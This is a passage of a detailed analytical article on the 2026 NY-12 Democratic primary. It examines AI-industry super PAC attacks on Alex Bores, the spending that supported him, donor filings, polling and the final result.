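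Some of this has a basis in fact. Bores worked at Palantir from November 2014 to March 2019, and the company had an ICE contract throughout. City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) reported that by the end he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. Such jobs could easily have paid hundreds of thousands of dollars over that time.

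The ad went wrong in saying what he was paid for. Bores says he never worked on the ICE contract, and neither Think Big nor the journalists who looked into his record produced evidence that he did. In an interview with The New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress in* (2026), he described his projects as follows:

- for the Justice Department, shutting down "pill mills" that supplied opioids, and recovering $20 billion from big banks over their role in the financial crisis;
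- for the Department of Veterans Affairs, improving hospital staffing;
- for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, tracking epidemics.

This is Bores's own summary, and it probably describes the work as favorably as possible. His campaign also said he had refused a government request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract.

Bores's name is on a 2018 patent for a database system, which is possible evidence for the claim that ICE uses "Bores' tech". His campaign told City & State that Palantir used this software to read big banks' loan records for the Justice Department and did not use it in its work for ICE.

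A more defensible version of Think Big's argument is that an engineer may help an agency without ever working on its contract, because a software company can reuse its products for many customers. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, hinted at this when he demanded that Bores disclose whether any products he had worked on were part of Palantir's relationship with ICE. But Think Big had already told viewers in its ad that they were. If Vlasto still needed to ask, Think Big did not have good grounds for stating it as fact.

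Ezra Klein, who hosted Bores on his New York Times podcast, said that Bores had worked for Palantir but that the rest of the attack was "not what you might call true". Two current and three former Palantir employees told Fast Company that the campaign was opportunistic. Some thought it misrepresented Bores's record, while others said Palantir's approach to its ICE work had changed since he left.

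### Why did Bores leave Palantir?

Bores responded to the ad by saying he had resigned on principle. "I quit their company over its ICE contract", he said in a statement to Wright, adding that he had given up "millions of dollars". His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said he had turned down stock options and refused to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Palantir's market value has since risen enormously, so those options might have become very valuable, but Bores could not have known that in 2019.

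In 2022 Bores said that he quit "when they made the decision to renew" the contract without the safeguards he had recommended, but ICE renewed it in August 2019, five months after he left. Cass said Bores had expected the renewal and made plans to leave when it became clear that Palantir would let ICE's deportation branch use its software.

That concern was not new. Palantir had said early in President Trump's first term that it worked only with the ICE branch that investigates crimes such as terrorism and trafficking, but in 2017 The Intercept reported that the deportation branch was using Palantir's system too. According to City & State, people inside and outside the company had been asking it to drop the contract well before Bores left, and he lined up a job at another AI company before going. He gave few details of how he had objected internally, beyond conversations with colleagues.

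All of this is consistent with his claim that ICE was a reason for leaving. People often look for another job before resigning over something they dislike, and the parties to a contract can decide to renew it months before they sign. But "I quit over the ICE contract" makes his departure sound more clear-cut than the record shows.

On 13 February, Bloomberg Law's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) reported that Bores had faced a claim about sexual comments at Palantir. Bores rejected the article's account of his departure. The claim makes his motives for leaving harder to judge, since he is the main source for them, but it is not a finding of misconduct and does not prove that he had no objection to the ICE work.

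### The cease-and-desist letter

Bores's campaign sent Think Big a letter on the weekend of 24 January demanding that it stop making "false and defamatory statements". The letter said the ad injured his "personal and professional standing" as well as his campaign. He sent similar letters to the television stations running the ad.

Letters to stations can matter more than letters to a super PAC because US broadcasters may refuse an outside group's ads and may face a defamation claim for running a false one. They can't censor a candidate's own ads. Bores's campaign accused Think Big of buying the airtime so late on Friday that stations could not pull the ad before Monday. Lupe Todd-Medina, a Democratic strategist speaking generally, told City & State that campaigns send such letters when they think an ad has crossed from gamesmanship into "outright lying".

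Think Big did not back down. Vlasto accused Bores of posturing and said "his own record shows years spent working inside the very systems he attacks". He called for a full account of Bores's work at Palantir, including his pay and the agencies he had served. On 26 January it was unclear whether any station planned to withdraw the ad, and no withdrawal has since come to light. Think Big kept spending after the letter, and by 19 February it had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages attacking Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

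### Why did the subject change from AI to Palantir?

The simplest reason is that AI regulation was a poor subject for an attack on a Manhattan Democrat. In a Gallup survey that Wright cited, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed the technology down. An ad telling voters that Bores had regulated AI companies might have won him support.

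ICE was a much better subject for an ad attacking Bores because it was the issue on which his opponents least wanted to be outdone. The candidates were competing over who would fight Trump hardest, and most of the leading ones, including Bores, wanted to abolish the agency. In January federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis, and Micah Lasher traveled there to join the protests the same weekend Bores's campaign sent its letter.

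Democrats were already attacking each other over Palantir when Think Big used the company against Bores. Ties to Palantir were hurting even Democrats who had never worked there. In Illinois, a rival attacked Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi over donations from the company's chief technology officer. Two Colorado Democrats promised to give tens of thousands of dollars to immigrant rights groups to offset money from Palantir employees. In the district next to Bores's, a different super PAC ran ads against Brad Lander, a former city comptroller, over the city's investments in the company.

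Timing may also have been a factor in the change. Hochul had signed the RAISE Act by January, so an ad about the bill could no longer influence a decision in Albany. This would explain it if Bores was right about the first ad's purpose, but Leading the Future has not said so.

Critics accused the super PAC of hypocrisy because Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's donors. Bores said its backers had profited from the ICE contract and were now using the money "to lie to New Yorkers and attack me". Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big. Campaign Legal Center found the same in the filings, so Lonsdale did not directly pay for the Palantir ad. But this does little to answer the charge of hypocrisy, because the two affiliates belong to one network with the same main funders, and Lonsdale publicly promoted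 the network's case against state AI laws.

Some of Bores's supporters overstated the accusation by calling the ads Palantir's own campaign. CNN corrected Wright's article to clarify that no current Palantir executives had donated to Leading the Future. Transformer's *Palantir*, a page in its campaign finance tracker, lists 24 contributions from Palantir employees to Bores totaling $32,650, about nine-tenths of the employee donations it records. Those gifts are awkward for a candidate who says he left the company in protest, but they also make it harder to present the race as Palantir against Bores.

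Leading the Future defended its campaign on grounds of character and policy. Vlasto said that, given Bores's rhetoric, the public was "entitled to full transparency" about his past. He also said Bores wanted to hand AI oversight to "Albany bureaucrats" to please "doomer supporters". Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson, repeated to NOTUS the group's case for a national framework. The Palantir ad made neither policy argument. Saltonstall told Bores in February that West Side Rag's readers seemed "almost confused" about what was going on.

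### Text messages and mail

Much of the campaign reached voters on paper and by text message. By late February, mailers and television ads called Bores an "expert in hypocrisy". In May, Nicole Gelinas, a journalist who lives in the district, told Bores she got several texts a day and a flyer on most days "telling me what a terrible person you are". She said a voter who was not following the race would have heard nothing else about it. Bores replied that he got them too, because he lived in the district.

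The best-documented mailer, from March, told voters that Bores had once received more than $100,000 in support from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had been convicted of fraud. It also claimed that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress". CoinDesk's *Sam Bankman Fried’s past political cash gives AI PAC fuel for going* confirmed the amounts in state election filings and reported that Bores was one of two state-level candidates in New York to get help from a PAC affiliated with Bankman-Fried.

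The Intercept (2022) reported at the time that Gabe Bankman-Fried, Sam's brother, had co-hosted a fundraiser for Bores's first Assembly campaign. So the mailer was broadly accurate about 2022, though it presented an affiliated PAC's help as support from Sam Bankman-Fried himself. The mailer also made a claim about the congressional race, but filings from a state election cannot show who was paying for a federal campaign four years later. Calling current donors "buddies" of a convicted fraudster implies a relationship that would need evidence for each donor.

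Think Big's spokesperson said Bores "refuses to acknowledge the connection", and his campaign did not respond to CoinDesk. The attack was strange coming from this network, because Vlasto had spoken for the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and CoinDesk noted that Think Big had ties to major crypto donors.

The mailer's cost is unclear. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Think Big spent about $340,000 against Bores on 16 March, four days before CoinDesk's article, but not how much of that paid for mail.

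### "Bought and sold"

By June, the main charge was that corporate interests controlled Bores. A Think Big commercial said they had "bought and sold" him. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026), Vlasto said that "Anthropic, its investors and the dark-money groups it funds" had spent millions to send Bores to Congress. Anthropic disputes that its own gift paid for federal campaigning.

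Outside groups had spent millions of dollars supporting Bores, and a voter could reasonably want to know that. But "bought" implies that the money changed what he did, and the ad offered no example of that. He introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, before either AI super PAC network existed. That June he publicly disputed the objections of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, which a politician controlled by the company would be unlikely to do. The groups probably supported Bores because of positions he already held, though large donations could still influence him later.

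Leading the Future also presented its spending as a response. On the day of the primary, its spokesperson told Janssen (2026), in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY*, that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war, and that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong". But in this race, Think Big had already spent the $1.1 million on attacks when Public First's Democratic arm announced $450,000 in support of Bores in February.

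Spending on the attacks rose sharply toward the end of the campaign. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 10 June, lists about $276,000 in new advertising against Bores, more than twice the full cost of the December ad. About $244,000 of that was for cable and streaming. The report does not identify the commercials.

### The replies on air

Bores welcomed the attention at first, sarcastically thanking the super PAC in November for its "partnership" in raising the issue of AI regulation. By June his allies were running their own commercials in response, and the exchange dominated part of a televised debate.

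During the 4 June debate on the local channel PIX11, Bores was trying to respond to an attack when the broadcast cut to a commercial break, according to the Associated Press report *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* (Izaguirre, 2026). Three of the five commercials were about him. The first was Think Big's "bought and sold" ad. In the second, a robotic voice introduced itself as an AI super PAC, paid for by "Trump's megadonors" and built to destroy Bores. The third presented him as a champion of the working class.

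The robot ad used the same tactic as the Palantir ad, tying an opponent to something Manhattan Democrats disliked. The robot ad was more accurate, since the network's main funders, Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, were both major Trump donors, but it left out that the network supported candidates from both parties.

When the debate resumed, Bores brought up the commercials, telling viewers they could now see that he was "nothing like the incessant text and mailers and TV ads" about him. He also said that he was "terrifying to Trump's megadonors and apparently to my opponents as well".

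Those opponents had already adopted some of Think Big's arguments. Lasher said early in the debate that Bores was telling "half the story" by leaving out the money that Anthropic and a cryptocurrency billionaire were spending to elect him. Jack Schlossberg said Bores's proposed AI rules were "a dream come true" for technology companies because the rules would give the companies too much control. That criticism is partly fair to make of the final RAISE Act, which lets each developer decide how much risk to accept, but Bores had first passed a stricter bill.

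Bores replied, "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" and called the attacks "Trump disinformation" from inside the party. His reply was unfair to Lasher, whose basic point about outside money was correct, and it did not address whether Bores would owe anything to the people spending it.

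## Who spent money for Bores, and how much did each side spend?

Outside groups spent roughly twice as much helping Bores as Think Big spent attacking him, though spending against him was higher for much of the campaign. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the rival Public First network, joined the race only in February. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* later reported $1.95 million spent against Bores and about $600,000 for him. By early June, Transformer's campaign finance tracker showed $5.5 million for Bores and $4.2 million against.

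Most of the money for Bores came at the end of the campaign. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported to the FEC on 10 June that it had spent $3.9 million on the race. Its final total was $13.2 million or $15.0 million, depending on the source. By either count, it reported spending more in the last two weeks than Think Big spent in the whole campaign.

### Adding up the filings

The table covers the five super PACs known to have reported independent expenditures for or against Bores.

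| Group | Position | Reported spending | Main documented donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against | $8.2 million | Leading the Future |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For | $13.2 million or $15.0 million | Public First Action, a nonprofit; Public First, a super PAC |
| You Can Push Back | For | At least $2.0 million | Chris Larsen |
| DREAM NYC | For | About $1.8 million | An Anthropic researcher and a financial trader |
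| Guardrails Alliance | For | About $0.3 million | Unions and progressive groups |
| **All groups for Bores** | | **$17.3 million to $19.1 million** | |
| **Both sides** | | **$25.5 million to $27.3 million** | |

Published totals differ mainly because sources give different amounts for Jobs and Democracy PAC. Transformer puts the PAC's spending for Bores at $15.03 million, while Citation Needed's *Public First* puts it at $13.2 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported $21.3 million for the two main networks, which matches the lower figure plus Think Big's spending and leaves out the three smaller groups. Rogelberg reported $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him, or $27 million in all, which matches the higher figure with the smaller groups included. Published totals of $19.3 million for Bores and $27.4 million overall are close to the result of that same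 calculation.

The Verge Today reported a higher total of $27.83 million, and WYSU reported more than $29 million from AI and technology groups. WYSU's figure is nearly $2 million more than these five groups' filings account for, so it may include spending by other organizations.

It is unclear why the two trackers disagree about Jobs and Democracy PAC. In the last weeks before an election, a super PAC must report spending within 24 hours and list it again in its next regular report, so a tracker can easily count the same ad twice. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists a digital ad purchase of $294,142 six times between 15 and 17 June. These could be separate purchases, since a campaign may divide its budget into equal parts. If these and the other identical amounts from that week were all repeats, the lower total would fall by more than $2 million.

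Some evidence also supports the higher figure. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that its database automatically replaces a filing when a group amends it. The tracker also shows that Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $20.07 million for all purposes by the end of September, enough to cover the $18.49 million in independent expenditures that Transformer attributes to it across all races. The higher figure is therefore possible but unproven. Even by the lowest figure, the groups supporting Bores outspent Think Big by several million dollars.

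Both networks put an unusually large share of their money into this one race. Transformer's *Think Big* shows that attacks on Bores made up 43% of the committee's independent expenditures through 1 December. The committee's next-largest expense was $1.43 million to support Jesse Jackson Jr. According to Sledge, the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the 2026 congressional primaries, so about 42% of that total concerned Bores.

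Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City, contributed $10 million to support Lasher, Rogelberg reported. Federal law limits an individual's direct gifts to a candidate to a few thousand dollars, so nearly all of this must have gone to an outside group. If that group spent the full amount, outside spending in the race was at least $35 million, including about $18 million to support Lasher or attack Bores, close to the amount spent to support Bores. The attacks could have helped any of Bores's rivals, but Lasher did not depend on Think Big to compete with the money for Bores.

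### Public First and Anthropic's $20 million

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, lead the Public First network. The network centers on Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI rules and does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) links the nonprofit to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First works with both parties. Public First reported no independent expenditures and passed most of its money to other committees.

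Jobs and Democracy PAC raised $20.7 million by the end of September, according to Transformer. Public First Action provided $15.4 million of that, or nearly three-quarters, and the Public First super PAC another $4.05 million. Voters could therefore see which committee was paying for an ad, but not which people or companies had supplied most of the money.

Anthropic is the best-known donor to Public First Action because it disclosed a $20 million gift. The company said the nonprofit could not use the money for federal election activity. Sledge described the condition more broadly, as a ban on using the money in elections. A nonprofit could still spend such a gift on lobbying or public education about AI.

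Public First Action had enough other money to follow this rule. In an Associated Press story carried by Newsday, Carson said the organization had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. By the end of June, it said it had raised $80 million. Either figure leaves enough to cover the $15.4 million that went to Jobs and Democracy PAC without Anthropic's gift. But the nonprofit's public accounts aren't detailed enough for outsiders to check which money it used.

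The restriction also matters less than it seems to. If Anthropic's gift pays for lobbying that the nonprofit would otherwise have funded from other donations, it frees those donations for election ads. Anthropic can truthfully say that its money did not buy ads for Bores, but the gift could still have allowed the group to buy more of them. How many more depends on what Public First Action would have spent on lobbying without the gift, which nobody outside the organization knows.

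Anthropic's $20 million is 40% of the $50 million total in Carson's account and a quarter of the $80 million reported in June, so the fundraising totals do not support Citation Needed's description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. The description could still be right if much of the undisclosed money came from people connected to the company. Sledge's article also links to a Reuters report dated 22 July about a $20 million Anthropic donation. If that was a second gift, it came a month too late to affect the primary.

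### Money from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's restriction did not apply to its employees' personal donations, some of which can be traced much more directly to the campaign for Bores. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers April to June, lists a $1 million donation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 4 May. Five other Anthropic employees gave almost $2.2 million in June. Together, the six provided more than 90% of what the super PAC raised that quarter. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) also reported that the committee's money came largely from Anthropic executives and staff.

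Judging by the dates, much of the money donated to Public First went to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was buying ads for Bores almost every day. Public First received $2.4 million between 8 and 11 June, all but $250,000 of it from Anthropic employees, and sent $2 million to the PAC on 12 June. Its transfers to the PAC totaled $3.3 million for the quarter. Jan Leike, a safety researcher and one of the Anthropic donors, also gave the PAC $100,000 directly.

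Josh Vlasto accused Anthropic and its investors of paying to elect Bores, and he was largely right about the people around the company. Anthropic's chief executive, several of its employees and one of its investors all gave large sums to groups that supported Bores. The filings do not show that the company itself paid for the ads.

### Larsen, DREAM NYC and the unions

Chris Larsen, a billionaire investor who co-founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple, pledged about $3.5 million to help Bores and gave it to a new super PAC, You Can Push Back. The committee's report for May shows that nearly all of its $3.52 million came from him.

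Only part of that money paid for ads about Bores. By the end of May the committee had reported $1.9 million in independent expenditures for him, almost $1.7 million of it for television, and it added at least $85,000 for digital ads in June. It had also spent about $1 million on operating costs, including $350,000 for "field program consulting". Published totals of ad spending exclude these costs, although some of them may have helped Bores. In a notice filed on 9 June, the committee also reported spending $949,000 for Manny Rutinel, a congressional candidate in Colorado.

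DREAM NYC was smaller and supported only Bores. An Anthropic machine learning researcher gave it $50,000 in December 2025 and another $240,000 in February, and a trader at the financial firm Jane Street gave $100,000. The committee had reported spending about $580,000 by early June and eventually reported about $1.8 million. The researcher's early gift made it easy for critics to connect the committee to Anthropic, but it was not a corporate donation.

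Guardrails Alliance had different funders, including the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors and the Working Families Party, a progressive party influential in New York, The American Prospect reported. Current and former technology workers also donated. In its first ads, released less than a week before the primary, the group told voters that "AI oligarchs" and a major Trump donor were trying to buy the seat.

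Guardrails Alliance announced a purchase of $250,000, while Citation Needed lists an estimated $285,000. The Next Web (2026) reported that the group had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million over the election cycle, so it spent only a small part of its money on Bores. The organizers said they were not trying to match Leading the Future's spending and wanted to give a "political home" to people who feared that the industry would buy elections. The group's support is some evidence that Bores appealed to groups with no stake in Anthropic, but its money made up less than 2% of the outside spending for him.

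### Direct donations to Bores

AI company employees also gave directly to Bores's campaign. An individual could give at most $3,500 for the primary and the same again for the general election, so these sums are much smaller. Transformer's tracker had the following totals in early June:

| Employer | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56 | $186,000 |
| Google | 30 | $73,800 |
| OpenAI | 21 | $57,500 |
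| Microsoft | 8 | $23,000 |
| Meta | 7 | $16,250 |

Anthropic's employees gave just over half of the $356,550. The tracker identifies them by the employer each donor reports, so it can miss people who leave that out or name a former employer. Politico Magazine had counted slightly more, $364,000, from AI company employees in the last quarter of 2025 alone, presumably because it included more companies.

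City & State (2026) found in February that almost half of the money Bores had raised came from California addresses and only 12% came from the district. Donors in Berkeley, a city of about 122,000 people, gave 17%, slightly more than donors in all of Manhattan. City & State connected this to Bores's career in technology and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has many members who worry about AI.

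Alyssa Cass, Bores's spokesperson, replied that he was raising money from "ordinary Americans wherever he can get it" because his opponents planned to spend $10 million against him. That is a fair reason to look for money outside the district, but it doesn't fully answer the concern, because a member of Congress who depends on donors in one distant professional community may be especially attentive to what it wants.

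### Objections to the spending for Bores

Bores asked for help against AI money, and more of it was eventually spent supporting him than opposing him. By June it was hard to call him the underdog in spending, though he had been one for months. His supporters could reply that they were responding to an attack. Larsen said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates who seek common-sense regulation". The threats came from Leading the Future rather than OpenAI, but he was right that Bores's opponents acted first, since Think Big started before the groups supporting him.

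That is a better explanation of why the groups entered the race than of how much they spent. They passed Think Big's total by early June and kept spending, so matching the attacks could no longer have been their only aim.

The spending also gave Bores's rivals a simple answer to his main campaign theme. In a debate, Jack Schlossberg told him he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied in a statement that the contest was between ideologies and that people who supported AI regulation, "from teachers to tech workers", had united behind him. The teachers' union funded ads for him, but only in the last week and on a small scale. Most of the identifiable money came from people in AI and cryptocurrency. This made Schlossberg's description easy for voters to believe, even though Bores's record on regulation began before the spending.

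Carson objected to the idea that his organization was Anthropic's tool. "It's two philosophical movements fighting it out," he told the Associated Press, adding that both had wealthy supporters. Citation Needed notes a different criticism, that Anthropic promotes rules that would benefit its own business. Anthropic's employees may sincerely worry about the dangers of AI while the company also gains from rules that its competitors find harder to meet. The final RAISE Act gives Anthropic little advantage of this kind, since its largest American competitors have the same duties.

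According to The Verge Today, Politico identified at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in support of Bores and found evidence suggesting a connection to the super PAC You Can Push Back. The posts did not disclose any connection, and the group declined to comment. Politico also asked DREAM NYC and Jobs and Democracy PAC whether they were responsible, which suggests it had become hard to tell who was promoting Bores.

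If Politico's evidence was right, You Can Push Back was hiding its own influence, though it was formed to resist hidden industry influence. This may have been legal. Federal rules require a disclaimer when a political committee pays a website to run an ad, but they are much looser about posts on someone's own account, even if a committee pays that person. You Can Push Back's FEC report uses descriptions such as "campaign consulting", which are too broad to show whether it paid for the posts. Campaign Legal Center had made a similar complaint about Think Big's reports.

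Supporters of stronger AI rules also had reason to ask why their side needed to beat Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Carson told the Associated Press that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and added, "We win either way." Taken literally, this makes spending $13 million or more hard to justify, because the money could have gone to races where the candidates disagreed about AI.

The best defense is that the network was trying to reassure other politicians. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that Public First Action wanted to show that anyone who led a push for AI regulation could count on its support. Carson made a similar promise when he announced the $80 million, saying that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Bores mattered more than Lasher for that purpose because he had written the bill and the industry had attacked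 him for it. Citation Needed's data also show no spending by the Public First network's super PACs against any Democrat, so the PACs opposed Lasher only by supporting Bores.

### OpenAI and Leading the Future

OpenAI distanced itself from Leading the Future before the primary, and people who work there disputed that the network represented the company. The filings do not list OpenAI as a donor, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, provided a third of everything the main super PAC raised. If the money is treated as one pool, the couple provided about $2.7 million of the $8.2 million that Think Big spent against Bores. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, provided almost all the rest.

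Brockman's gifts are still relevant to OpenAI because he is one of its most senior leaders and his views on regulation overlap with its stated preference for a single federal standard. Bores's supporters had a basis for mentioning OpenAI, but Larsen went too far in attributing the super PAC's threats to the company.

Anthropic gave corporate money, with a condition on its use, to a network that supported Bores. There is no record of a comparable gift from OpenAI to the other side, although the race is usually described as OpenAI against Anthropic. But OpenAI's Brockman personally gave Leading the Future more than twelve times what Anthropic's Amodei gave Public First.

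OpenAI employees made 21 direct contributions to Bores, whom Brockman opposed, and one employee gave $5,000 to Public First in the final weeks of the campaign.

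## Did the spending against Bores cost him the primary?

Micah Lasher beat Alex Bores by 4,303 votes out of nearly 108,000. Early returns were close, but the Associated Press called the race shortly after 10 p.m., according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. The final count below nearly matches the election-night figures in PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026), 39.0% for Lasher and 35.0% for Bores.

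| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Three others and write-ins | 2,187 | 2.0% |

Lasher easily won the Upper West Side, which he represents in the Assembly. Bores did best in the younger parts of the district and won Midtown, Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. But Lasher took many precincts on the Upper East Side, Bores's home ground, that observers had expected Bores to win.

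In his concession speech, Bores said he hadn't entered the race "to make a point about AI", but that some very powerful people had decided to make an example of him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," according to Rogelberg. No AI group had spent heavily to elect Lasher, but Think Big had spent $8.2 million attacking Bores, his closest rival.

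### What did the polls show?

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash then lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. The single-digit figure is unconfirmed because no public poll from before the group's announcement in November 2025 has been found. The earliest available poll, conducted by Schoen Cooperman from 4 to 9 February, put Bores at 9% and Lasher at 8%. Think Big's ads had been running for about two months by then.

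Calvin may well be right about where Bores began, but Lasher was just as low in February and finished higher, without an AI super PAC attacking him. Most of the district had never heard of either Assembly member, so both could expect to gain support as the vote approached.

Three polls from late February differed on how far Bores had risen. Leading the Future's own poll had him at 11% and Lasher at 6%. City & State's *Poll* (2026) reported a survey for George Conway's campaign that had Bores and Lasher tied at 11%. Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026) had Bores first with 20%, one point ahead of Lasher. Transformer received that poll from Public First Action, while *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress* attributed it to DREAM NYC. Both groups supported Bores.

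Chance alone is unlikely to explain a nine-point gap, since GQR (2026), Conway's pollster, gave a margin of error of 4.4 points. The polls also asked different questions. GQR told people nothing about the candidates first, so City & State thought the GQR results mostly measured name recognition. Public Policy Polling asked for opinions of all four leading candidates before asking about the vote, which may have helped the lesser-known candidates. Sponsors can also choose which polls to release.

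Only two of the polls below had a known sponsor with no stake in the race. Emerson College Polling conducted one for the television station PIX11, and AARP (2026), which represents older Americans, commissioned a poll of Democrats aged 50 and over. Several others, including Hart Research's *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026), came from firms whose clients are not identified.

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Sponsor | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
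|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | Not identified | 300 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% | 33% |
| 22–24 February | Schoen Cooperman | Leading the Future | 300 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | A group supporting Bores | 608 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR | Conway's campaign | 500 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
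| 9–13 March | Hart Research | Not identified | 404 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 28% |
| 16–22 April | Honan Strategy Group | Not identified | 300 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research | Not identified | 400 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | Not identified | 910 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
| 12–14 May | GQR | Probably Conway's campaign | 500 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | 20%, including other candidates |
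| 16–17 May | Emerson College Polling | PIX11 | 425 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| 27 May–1 June | Siena Research Institute | AARP | 416, aged 50 and over | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% | 21% |

Comparing polls by the same firm avoids some of these problems. Between March and May, Bores gained two points and Lasher six in Hart's polls. In GQR's polls, Bores gained fifteen and Lasher twelve, though far fewer respondents were without a candidate in the May poll, which would inflate both gains. Schlossberg fell in both series. Neither series shows Bores losing support while Think Big was attacking him.

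In mid-May, an Emerson poll had Lasher ahead by two points, well within its margin of error. Lasher finished 17 points above his share in that poll, and Bores finished 15 points above his. If the poll was about right, voters who decided in the last five weeks, when the campaign's advertising was heaviest, split almost evenly between the two.

### Evidence that the attacks hurt him

The strongest evidence comes from comparing voters' opinions of Bores and Lasher. In the Public Policy Polling survey, 25% viewed each man favorably, but 19% viewed Bores unfavorably and only 9% viewed Lasher that way. In Hart's March poll, 37% were positive about each, while 17% were negative about Bores and 6% about Lasher. The two men held the same office and had similar politics, and when The New Yorker asked Bores for a policy disagreement with Lasher, he could not name one. The most obvious difference between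 them at that point was a $2 million negative campaign against Bores.

Voters had noticed that campaign. In a Public Policy Polling survey, 56% said that what they had recently seen, heard or read about Bores was mostly negative, and 9% said it was mostly positive. The gap was smaller in Hart's poll, where 20% said they had received mostly negative information about him in the past few weeks, 14% said mostly positive, and 53% said they had received none.

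Some of the extra dislike of Bores may have come from his being better known. Among people in Hart's poll who had an opinion, 31% viewed him negatively, about the same as Schlossberg's 33% and lower than Conway's 43%. Only Lasher was much lower, at 14%. Bores might have been as well liked as Lasher without Think Big's spending, or Lasher may have been unusually inoffensive.

Public Policy Polling found that 15% of voters over 65 viewed Bores favorably and 26% unfavorably. Among voters aged 18 to 45, 40% viewed him favorably and 10% unfavorably. Yet 58% of each group said that what they had heard about him was mostly negative. Younger voters seem to have heard the attacks and liked him anyway, perhaps because they also knew who was paying for the attacks.

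That mattered in a district where voters over 65 made up 40% of the poll's sample. By the end of May, AARP's polling showed Lasher leading by 11 points among Democrats aged 50 and over. An attack that worked mainly on older people could explain this lead, but so could older voters' loyalty to Nadler, who endorsed Lasher.

Both sets of favorability ratings date from before Think Big had spent a quarter of its eventual total, so they cannot show whether the remaining $6 million made more people dislike Bores or mostly repeated the message to people who already did.

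### Evidence that they helped him

West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* (2026) reported in March that Bores thought the attack ads were helping voters learn his name. The polls give this some support. In Hart's survey, 54% of likely voters had an opinion of Bores, compared with 43% for Lasher. Among voters familiar with all four leading candidates, Bores led Lasher by 38% to 24%. That group may have been small, and people who know four candidates three months before a primary follow politics unusually closely, so other voters might not have shared their preference even after learning about the candidates.

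The attack also brought him money and allies. By the end of 2025 he had raised more than $2.2 million to Lasher's $1.4 million, though he raised some of it before Leading the Future named him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) described the groups that supported him as "another wing of Silicon Valley" coming to his rescue. Those groups eventually spent about twice as much as Think Big. If spending for a candidate moves about as many votes per dollar as spending against him, outside AI money gained Bores votes on balance.

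The spending for Bores and the spending against him may not have been equivalent. Think Big's ads came first, when voters were forming their impressions. Most of the money for Bores came late and may have reached people who had already decided or were tired of the ads. It also made it easier for Schlossberg and Lasher to present him as the AI industry's candidate.

Brad Carson of Public First said just before the vote that AI had "propelled Alex to the forefront of this race", according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026). He added that even a very narrow loss would prove there was political support for regulating AI. But Carson's network had spent millions on the race, so it had a reason to present a possible defeat favorably.

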